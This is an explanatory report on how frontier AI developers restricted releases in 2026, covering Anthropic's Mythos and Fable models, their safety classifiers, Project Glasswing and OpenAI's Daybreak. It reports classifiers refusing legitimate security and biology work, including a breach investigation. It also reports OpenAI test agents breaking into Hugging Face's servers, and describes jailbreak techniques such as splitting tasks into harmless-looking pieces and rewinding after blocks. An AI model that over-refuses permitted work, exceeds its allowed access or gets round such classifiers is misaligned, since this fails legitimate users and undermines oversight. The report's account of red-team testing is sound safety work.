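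Acting on expectations makes sense here because test scores show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened. But it also makes the judgement harder to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR's earlier *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was also hard to check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this problem but argued that publishing the details could show others how to go faster.

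Meeting the threshold did not by itself block any release. Anthropic's plans for this stage include ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of AI development inside the company, and better internal testing of its safeguards. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

Some restrictions followed that month. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that on 30 November the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses any new frontier model to improve future ones. He recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. The article does not link any of these steps to the threshold, but the 14-day wait addresses the same danger. Restricting customers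 would do little about a model that speeds up its developer's own research, so Anthropic restricted one use of the model inside the company.

### What the law attaches to release

Company frameworks served as a foundation for the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to GovAI. Whether these laws cover a model depends mainly on the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, because a developer can count these before anyone knows what the model can do. But this number measures ability only roughly, and a more efficient model may be dangerous yet fall below the threshold.

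The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. It can fine developers and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary code of practice, which commits them to release a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. The code lists staged access as a possible safeguard, so the EU comes closest of the three to writing granular deployment into law.

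SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law addresses catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. It does not require developers to get permission before release.

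New York adopted the RAISE Act in December 2025, with the same 10²⁶ threshold as California's law and largely similar duties. The legislature's original bill would have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that ban, and its duties begin in January 2027. The federal government issued a separate executive order in June 2026, the same month OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers.

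California requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish, which gives them a reason to promise less in their legally binding documents. OpenAI keeps its legal framework separate from its Preparedness Framework, which it says may go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also covers regulatory requirements in separate documents, to keep its main policy focused on the most serious risks. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised Anthropic's legal framework as the weaker of its two frameworks, with no binding rules on internal use. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei responded by listing decisions that had involved some sacrifice by Anthropic, including supporting SB 53 and delaying its Mythos model. Calvin also objected to a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. The bill would override significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's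 reading, stop states from blocking dangerous releases.

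## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: a model for selected organisations only

Claude Mythos Preview, whose delay Amodei listed among Anthropic's sacrifices, was a general-purpose model that was unusually good at breaking into software. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and gave it to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important systems before attackers had a similar model.

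Anthropic's own rules did not require it to limit the release. In the system card, the safety assessment it publishes with a major model, Anthropic said the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy and judged that catastrophic risks remained low. The company's most restrictive release up to then was therefore based on a new judgement about one ability rather than on a written threshold.

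### What Anthropic found in testing

A software flaw becomes dangerous when someone writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to crash a machine, steal data or take control. Anthropic's earlier models were good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them, while Mythos Preview could do both, usually without human help.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers tested the model. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system with no internet connection and told the model to find a security vulnerability. They ran many copies at once and pointed each at a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked as most likely to contain flaws. Each copy read the code, guessed where the program might fail and ran it to check. A final copy then judged whether each reported flaw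 was real and important.

The tests turned up zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them) in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It checked that the end of each reported stretch was plausible, but not the start. An attacker could claim a start about two billion positions from the real one, which made the arithmetic wrap round like an old car's mileage counter. OpenBSD then calculated that the same position was both before the gap and after everything received so far. It deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crashed. The thousand runs that uncovered this flaw also produced several dozen other findings, and together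 cost less than $20,000.

Another of the headline flaws was less serious than it sounded. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes a 16-year-old bug in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. Carlini and colleagues did not rate the bug critical and thought attackers would struggle to build a working exploit from it.

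Mythos Preview differed most clearly from older models in writing exploits. Anthropic gave its models known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. Claude Opus 4.6, its next-best model, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so in 181 of 250 attempts. In another test, researchers ran the models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the crashes on a five-step scale of severity. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once, while Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

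Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so other developers could expect it to appear in their models too.

### Why Anthropic kept the model from the public

The case for withholding the model was mostly about timing. When Anthropic announced it, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found, and anyone else with the model might have found the same ones. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They point to fuzzers, which bombard software with random input until it breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now rely on them. Attackers could still benefit more in the short run, because repairs take time. A limited release would let the organisations responsible for the most important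 software start repairs early.

Anthropic also had no filter it trusted to separate attackers from defenders. Its classifiers looked for three kinds of request: those with almost no innocent purpose, such as writing a computer worm; risky ones with some legitimate uses, such as writing exploits; and everyday security work, such as looking for flaws. For Glasswing partners, the classifiers recorded these requests but did not block them, since blocking would have stopped the partners' work. Anthropic planned to block the first kind, and usually the second, in any capable model it released to the public.

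In biology, by contrast, Anthropic kept its blocking classifiers on for the partners too, and controlled who could get an exemption. The strictness of a partner's safeguards therefore depended on the subject.

Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but that it eventually wanted to offer models of the same class at scale. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first. Glasswing therefore gave selected organisations access to one model, as part of a longer staged plan for the whole class. In June, as the next stage, Anthropic released a successor with two sets of safeguards.

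### How Anthropic chose its partners

Anthropic named eleven outside partners at launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 organisations it did not name, bringing the total to about 50. It offered participants up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Some of the partners, Google in particular, compete with Anthropic in AI.

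The main criterion for selection was how many people depend on an organisation's software. A few well-chosen partners could protect a very large number of people, because when the maker of a popular operating system fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. This brought the total to about 200, the figure in the headline of CTV News' *Anthropic Mythos access to grow four-fold to about 200 Glasswing partners*, though some accounts give 150 as the total. Many of the new members came from industries largely missing from the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, and it required each to meet its security standards before getting access.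 It named the industries but not the organisations, so outsiders could not check the selection.

In August Anthropic widened access differently, by letting business customers of its code-scanning product, Claude Security, have their software scanned by Mythos 5, the successor model. Customers received only the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) describes this as widening access without letting most people use the model directly. Customers who can only request a code scan have much less room for misuse than those who can ask the model anything. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced a $35 million fund for open-source security.

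On 6 October, six months after starting with a single list of approved organisations, Anthropic launched a programme with three tiers of access for security professionals. It moved Glasswing's members into one of them, called Specialized Access. The number of users was still far below what Anthropic thought necessary. In June it had written that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

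### What the head start produced

The best-documented result comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Earlier in the year, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) had reported 22 flaws from two weeks of work with Opus 4.6. The two efforts may have differed in length and staffing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model. But because Mozilla fixed all 271 flaws, they are stronger evidence than flaws that were only reported.

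Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), updated on 22 May, reported that the company's first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month, and that most had found hundreds each. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Outsiders cannot verify the 10,000 figure because partners usually repair their own products quietly. Anthropic did not say how many of the flaws had been fixed, but there were indirect signs of extra repair work, including a Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times the usual number of patches.

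Anthropic initially restricted what partners could do with their findings. By May it was letting them share findings more widely, including with regulators and open-source maintainers, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*.

### The repair backlog

Results are easier to check for open-source software because anyone can inspect the code. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and publishes a running count of what happened to the findings.

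By 22 May, the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. If that rate held for all 6,202, nearly 3,900 would be serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

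Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most of the reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Some maintainers had probably made repairs without announcing them. The rest were overloaded, and a few asked Anthropic to slow down. Reviewers have to reproduce each flaw and check that nobody has already fixed it, and then a maintainer has to write a repair that doesn't break anything else. With the model, finding flaws had become much faster than checking and repairing them.

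The backlog then grew. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities and knew of 97 patches, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard listed 5,087 reports and 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The share patched had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws with no known patch had tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

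Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, gives a much harsher account, based on Anthropic's ledger, a public register of individual findings. He examined the ledger in September (Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*) and again in November (VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026)).

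| Status of Anthropic's findings | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Found in total | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entered in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings in two months but marked only 15 more as fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) also reported the November figures, including Garrity's point that maintainers had fixed well under 1% of all findings.

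That percentage is accurate but misleading. It divides the fixes by all 37,966 findings, including more than 31,000 that outside reviewers had not yet examined. It also counts only the 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger, although Anthropic knew of 629 patches. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, says the second figure is larger because it includes patches from maintainers who never answered Anthropic's report. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a flaw as patched if a fix appeared after Anthropic reported it. Even by the larger figure, about seven of every eight flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers remained unpatched.

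Garrity also questions Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are genuine, because Anthropic has withdrawn many of them or marked them as duplicates. The figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms had reviewed, about 17% of the total. Anthropic counts duplicates as genuine, which is reasonable for measuring whether the model can recognise a flaw but not for measuring how much useful work it has produced, since someone else had often found the flaw already. According to VulnCheck, the security company AISLE had supplied a fix for one flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it.

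Some of the checking has moved from Anthropic to the maintainers. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without review by an outside firm. Anthropic says that maintainers asked for these, and in October it launched a free scanner that sends unreviewed findings to projects that opt in. In May, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project behind curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet, spent hours checking five flaws that Anthropic had described as confirmed, and was left with one of low severity. Of 34 later reports that the project published, it rejected 19, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

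The model also tends to overstate how serious flaws are. In April, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. But in a later analysis cited by KIberblick, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Maintainers who get too many exaggerated warnings may start to ignore the real ones.

VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, so it has some interest in the dispute, but most of its figures come from Anthropic's own records. Anthropic largely accepts the diagnosis. In May it said that verification, reporting and patching had become the bottleneck, and it expected other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. The head start will have achieved little for open-source flaws that are still unrepaired when those models arrive.

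### How dangerous was the model?

Some security professionals thought the alarm was exaggerated. In *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, Elze (2026) called the model "legitimately impressive" but complained that his industry was again forgetting how attackers usually break into organisations. Garrity wondered whether Glasswing was mainly a marketing campaign.

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran the most useful outside test. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network that an attacker could take over only by completing 32 linked steps, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in three of ten attempts.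 It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, of an industrial site, but Anthropic reported in May that it had since solved it.

The simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly protected networks once it had a way in, but could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. These findings support Anthropic's claim that the model was a real advance, but not the idea that it could break into anything.

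AISLE challenged the claim that the model was unusually good at finding flaws. It tested eight open models on a vulnerability Anthropic had highlighted, and all eight identified it, including a very small one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. If cheap models that anyone can download can recognise such flaws, withholding Mythos Preview protected less than Anthropic implied. Anthropic had already conceded part of this in April, when Carlini and colleagues wrote that public models were "extremely competent" at finding vulnerabilities and urged defenders to start using them immediately. Anthropic was more concerned about exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the model's ability to build complete attacks as one of the main reasons for the limited release. AISLE's result does not address that ability.

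Another independent researcher criticised the Firefox exploit figures on three grounds. Opus 4.6, not Mythos Preview, had found the flaws used in the test. The test environment left out the browser's sandbox, which stops malicious code from reaching the rest of the computer. Almost all the successful attempts relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already patched. Without those two flaws, Mythos Preview achieved full control in fewer than 5% of attempts, compared with 72% when they were included.

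All three points are correct, and Anthropic had disclosed them in its own documents, so the 181 exploits were not 181 ways of breaking into Firefox. The critic also claimed, wrongly, that Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did better than Mythos Preview once the two flaws were removed. Sonnet 4.6 improved on its own earlier score, but Mythos Preview still beat it. According to the system card, Mythos Preview could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably.

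Later tests gave Anthropic a stronger answer. ExploitBench, created by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome, and leaves V8's internal sandbox switched on. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so for any flaw with the same tools, though one did for two flaws with specialised software. Anthropic ran the tests on its own models, but the benchmark's creators checked the results. Full control of V8 is roughly control of one browser tab, so an attacker would still need to escape from the tab to take over the computer. Carlini and colleagues say Mythos Preview did this in one case by chaining four flaws together, but they withheld the details because the flaws were unpatched.

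Garrity instead looks at which flaws attackers have exploited. By November he had linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. The low number could mean that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that the programme worked, because a flaw repaired before anyone else discovers it never appears in an attack. Telling these explanations apart would require a comparison with similar flaws that nobody reported.

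### Who got in and who was left out

Bloomberg News reported on 21 April that a few people in a private online group had gained access to the model without permission on the day of the announcement. Such a breach matters more for a model like this than for a public chatbot, because Anthropic relied on vetting its partners, rather than blocking their dangerous requests, to prevent cyber misuse. The unrepaired flaws are also valuable. In IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers—mostly* (2026), Nick Reese, who teaches at New York University, called the programme's collection of flaws "a big target" for governments and criminals.

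Many public officials praised the restriction, including Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, and Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, argued that the restriction was better founded than OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 in 2019, because OpenAI had feared something vague while Anthropic had actual exploits. Ed Skoudis, who runs a company that tests clients' defences, saw a chance to fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

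Most complaints were about which organisations had been chosen. JPMorganChase was a launch partner, and several other large American banks began testing the model in April after US officials urged them to. Many European banks had no access, and by May the French developer Mistral was building a model for them. Brett Goldstein argued in the *New York Times* that the model itself put individuals and smaller teams at a disadvantage in cybersecurity.

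Anthropic's reasoning partly answers this. A small firm that runs Microsoft's software benefits when Microsoft repairs it, without needing the model. But a bank also runs software that it wrote itself, which no outside partner will scan. Patches can even increase the danger for organisations that are slow to install them. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could use the public notice of a flaw and the code that repaired it to build a working exploit without human help. Anyone with a similar model could do the same, and a firm that takes months to install updates would be exposed for all that time. Anthropic advised companies to install patches faster and to use its public models in the meantime.

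At a conference in Singapore in April, a member of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to the model and Anthropic refused, according to the *New York Times*. US officials were almost certain that the Chinese government was behind the request, but the Chinese embassy denied this involvement. The refusal was consistent with Anthropic's launch announcement, which named China among the sources of state-sponsored attacks and said that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. Glasswing therefore aimed partly to protect software that everyone uses and partly to favour one group of countries. These aims conflict because Chinese companies also run shared software such as Linux and benefit from its repairs.

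Anthropic suggested at launch that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually be best placed to run such work. Anthropic still runs the three-tier programme that absorbed Glasswing in October.

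## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026: one model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview partly because it had no filter it trusted to separate attackers from defenders. By 9 June 2026 it thought it had one, and released a new model under two names. It sold Claude Fable 5 to everyone and limited Claude Mythos 5 to approved users, beginning with the partners in Project Glasswing. The two have the same weights and price, and differ only in their safeguards.

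The model underlying Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was no less capable at hacking than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from public release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit in 88% of its attempts at the Firefox test, compared with 71% for Mythos Preview and 9% for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's strongest public model until then. The AI Security Institute also found Mythos 5 about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. The safety of the public release therefore depended mostly on the classifiers around the model.

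### From a flagged request to a weaker model

Suppose a programmer asks Fable to speed up a company's billing system, then to write an exploit for a flaw in software the system uses. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens every exchange. It passes suspicious ones to a language model trained to recognise misuse, which takes the probe's result into account when determining whether to block them. These safeguards should block the exploit while allowing the billing work.

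On Anthropic's website and in its apps, Opus 4.8 answers the blocked request and the programmer sees a notice saying so. Through the API, a blocked request returns a refusal by default, with a category of reason. Customers who want a fallback have to switch on the one to Opus or write their own. If a company doesn't plan for these refusals, a product it built on Fable could stop halfway through a job.

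In its launch post, Anthropic named three areas that the classifiers cover. In cybersecurity, they cover exploits and other steps of an attack, including work that could equally be done for defence. For that work, Anthropic directed security professionals to Opus 4.8 through a scheme that verifies their identity. When Anthropic ran Fable's classifiers on attempts to exploit known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns, so an attack may make some progress before the classifiers interrupt it.

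Fable's biology and chemistry classifiers are much broader than those of earlier Claude models, which blocked only a narrow set of requests related to weapons. Fable hands most requests on these subjects to Opus. Anthropic was worried about well-funded groups doing dangerous research, and its tests had shown how much the model could contribute. One test used unpublished data from a gene therapy company and asked models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models without any training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a better treatment or a more dangerous virus.

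The third area is distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic feared that rival developers would copy much of Fable's ability this way and release the result without safeguards.

As with Mythos Preview, Anthropic went further than its written rules required. No capability threshold automatically triggered the cybersecurity classifiers or the broader biology ones. Anthropic placed the model in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk and judged that it fell short of the threshold for helping to create novel biological weapons. The company called the biological weapons judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up an expert team.

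A fourth set of classifiers covers work on building frontier AI models, such as designing the systems that train them, because Anthropic did not want to speed up developers with weaker protections than its own. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, recounts that the company first planned to hide this safeguard. Anthropic would have secretly made Fable's answers less useful by altering the request or steering the model's internal state. After a strong backlash, the company switched within 48 hours to a visible fallback to Opus. The hidden version would have damaged trust well beyond AI research, because any customer who got a poor answer could have wondered whether Anthropic had spoiled it on purpose.

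Users with approval get some of these safeguards lifted, and the settings depend on their field.

| Who | Requests on hacking | Requests on biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| The public, using Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Mostly Opus 4.8 |
| Glasswing partners, using Mythos 5 | The new model | Mostly Opus 4.8 |
| Approved biology researchers (planned at launch) | Opus 4.8 | The new model |

The names are labels for these settings, and Anthropic used them inconsistently. In its launch post, it called the biologists' version Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in another.

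### What ordinary users gained

Under the April arrangement, people outside Glasswing could not use Anthropic's best model, but Fable let them use it for everything except the flagged subjects. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable had made a change throughout a 50-million-line codebase in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Users whose requests the classifiers flagged were no worse off than before, since they would have been using Opus 4.8 anyway.

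Anthropic had tuned the classifiers to block too much rather than too little, so that it could release the model sooner. It reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks as well as mistakes, and it averages over users who mostly never ask about risky subjects. Specialists had a very different experience. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable fall back to Opus on about 8% of its tasks, mostly on science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly all its questions about biology and cybersecurity.

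In the system card's test of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, Fable refused 0.01% through the API and 0.49% on the website, where Opus 4.8 also refused 0.49%. The test presumably counted any request that Opus answered in Fable's place as answered, so these low rates don't measure how often the classifiers wrongly flagged harmless requests.

Anthropic also limited access to Fable for a reason unrelated to safety. It expected more demand than its computers could handle, so it planned to include the model in subscription plans only until 22 June, then charge for it separately until it had more capacity.

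### What now depended on the classifiers

An outsider who wanted to misuse Mythos Preview first had to get into the account of an approved organisation. With Fable, anyone could open an account and try to get past the classifiers. Anthropic was most worried about a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks most of the dangerous abilities at once. A narrow jailbreak, which works for one task, does less damage because the attacker has to find a new method for each task.

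The launch post reported that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, for rewards, without finding one. The system card shows that this evidence is weaker than it sounds, since most attempts were on Opus 4.8 behind similar classifiers. Fable itself faced a smaller private contest, in which none of the 2,000 submissions succeeded. Participants in the contests could not run highly automated attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, which a real attacker might do.

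Anthropic's own automated attacker could rewind and split a task into harmless-looking pieces. It got Fable to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7. This is better evidence that the new classifiers were an improvement, although many of the tasks were simple.

Human experts got further. Within hours, testers at the AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that got Fable to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a whole one. They were still working on this when Anthropic released the model. Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI safeguards, took five days to adapt an earlier method to the launch version of the classifiers. It used the adapted method to get Opus 4.8, which had nearly the same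 safeguards as Fable, to exploit a flaw in Firefox.

Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfect, and planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. To do that, it needed to see what attackers were doing, so it began keeping all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. The company promised not to train on this data, but acknowledged that the policy had a real downside for its relations with customers.

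### The order of 12 June

On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, three days after the release, the US Commerce Department issued Anthropic an order barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model, wherever they lived. The department used export controls, which treat giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a kind of export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this an escalation in the use of such controls on AI.

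Anthropic shut down both models for all customers. According to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*, the company later explained that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The reported reason was a jailbreak that got Fable to look for software flaws despite its classifiers. Financial Express attributes the discovery to researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had described its evidence only verbally.

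The order was a poor fit for this reason. A jailbreak works for anyone who uses it, so if Anthropic had been able to sort its customers by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak. The government may have used export control because it was the quickest power available.

### Was the jailbreak a reason to withdraw the model?

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It later tested several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8, and reported that they identified the same flaws. Opus 4.8 answers when Fable's classifiers block a request, so in this demonstration users could have gotten the same results from the fallback without the jailbreak. Independent security experts, including Alex Stamos, a former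 head of security at Facebook, also saw no risk beyond that of other public models.

Officials said little publicly about their side. Benno Kass, the Commerce Department's spokesman, spoke of keeping America the global leader in AI "while safeguarding our security" (Fortune, 27 June 2026). When the order ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 1 July 2026).

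Officials could have made a better argument for the order. The jailbreak's discoverers had got past the classifiers, and although they found only minor flaws, others might have found serious ones the same way. Anthropic itself had said the model could do serious damage without safeguards. A short suspension would have given the government time to find out what else the jailbreak made possible. This argument justifies a pause of a few days more easily than one of 18, and it doesn't explain the order's focus on foreigners.

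The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* noted the irony that Anthropic had spent months warning how dangerous these models were and now had to argue that models already on the market could do the same. The two positions are awkward together but compatible, because the April warnings were mainly about exploits and the demonstration only involved finding flaws.

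Anthropic also objected to the precedent, saying that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks and that withdrawing models over them would essentially halt new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. The test results support this, since the AI Security Institute had found a limited jailbreak of Fable before launch and Anthropic published the finding with the model. Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

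### The return of both models

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The department's letter did not mention Fable, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This order makes sense if the concern was jailbreaks, because Mythos users had no cybersecurity classifiers to bypass.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter telling Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export them. Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier aimed at the reported jailbreak, which it blocked in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak had exposed nothing dangerous, and warned that the classifier would also flag more ordinary coding and debugging requests.

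The dispute had been hard to settle partly because developers and governments had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the draft includes a standard definition of a universal jailbreak and guidance on how developers should respond to each level. Anthropic also invited security researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable for review. A shared scale could allow a more limited response to a narrow jailbreak, such as adding a classifier while the model stays online, provided that governments accept the developers' ratings.

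### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic kept the split when it released version 5.1 in September, but changed who could get Mythos and on what terms. In June, Mythos 5 had gone to organisations that Anthropic picked for Glasswing. Mythos 5.1 was available only through Anthropic's trusted access programmes, with safeguards designed to support work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). Its intended users now included biology researchers, whose access had only been planned in June.

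Anthropic changed the public version in response to complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. It estimated that Fable 5.1 would cost 25% less than Fable 5 for typical work billed by the token (a word or piece of a word). On 9 November it released version 5.2, again as both Fable and Mythos.

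## OpenAI's Daybreak programme: more access for verified security workers

Fable's classifiers screen requests by their content and apply the same rules to most users. OpenAI gives more weight to who the user is. Its programme for security workers, now called Daybreak, checks applicants' identity and purpose, then loosens the safeguards for those who pass. Individuals and companies can apply to join Daybreak, whereas Anthropic chose the members of Glasswing itself.

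When defenders and attackers send the same request, a single refusal rule either blocks the defenders or helps the attackers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code" and acknowledges that earlier restrictions had made honest security work harder.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigators needed to reverse engineer what the attackers had done, but the safeguards on advanced models, including Claude Opus and Fable, mistook this work for an attempt to write an exploit and blocked it. The company used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

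### From an identity check to two tiers

OpenAI announced its plan for tiered access in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025). Its models' scores on a set of hacking exercises had risen from 27% to 76% in three months, and OpenAI had begun preparing for each new model as though it might reach the High level of cybersecurity capability. It argued that neither withholding knowledge nor vetting customers would be enough alone.

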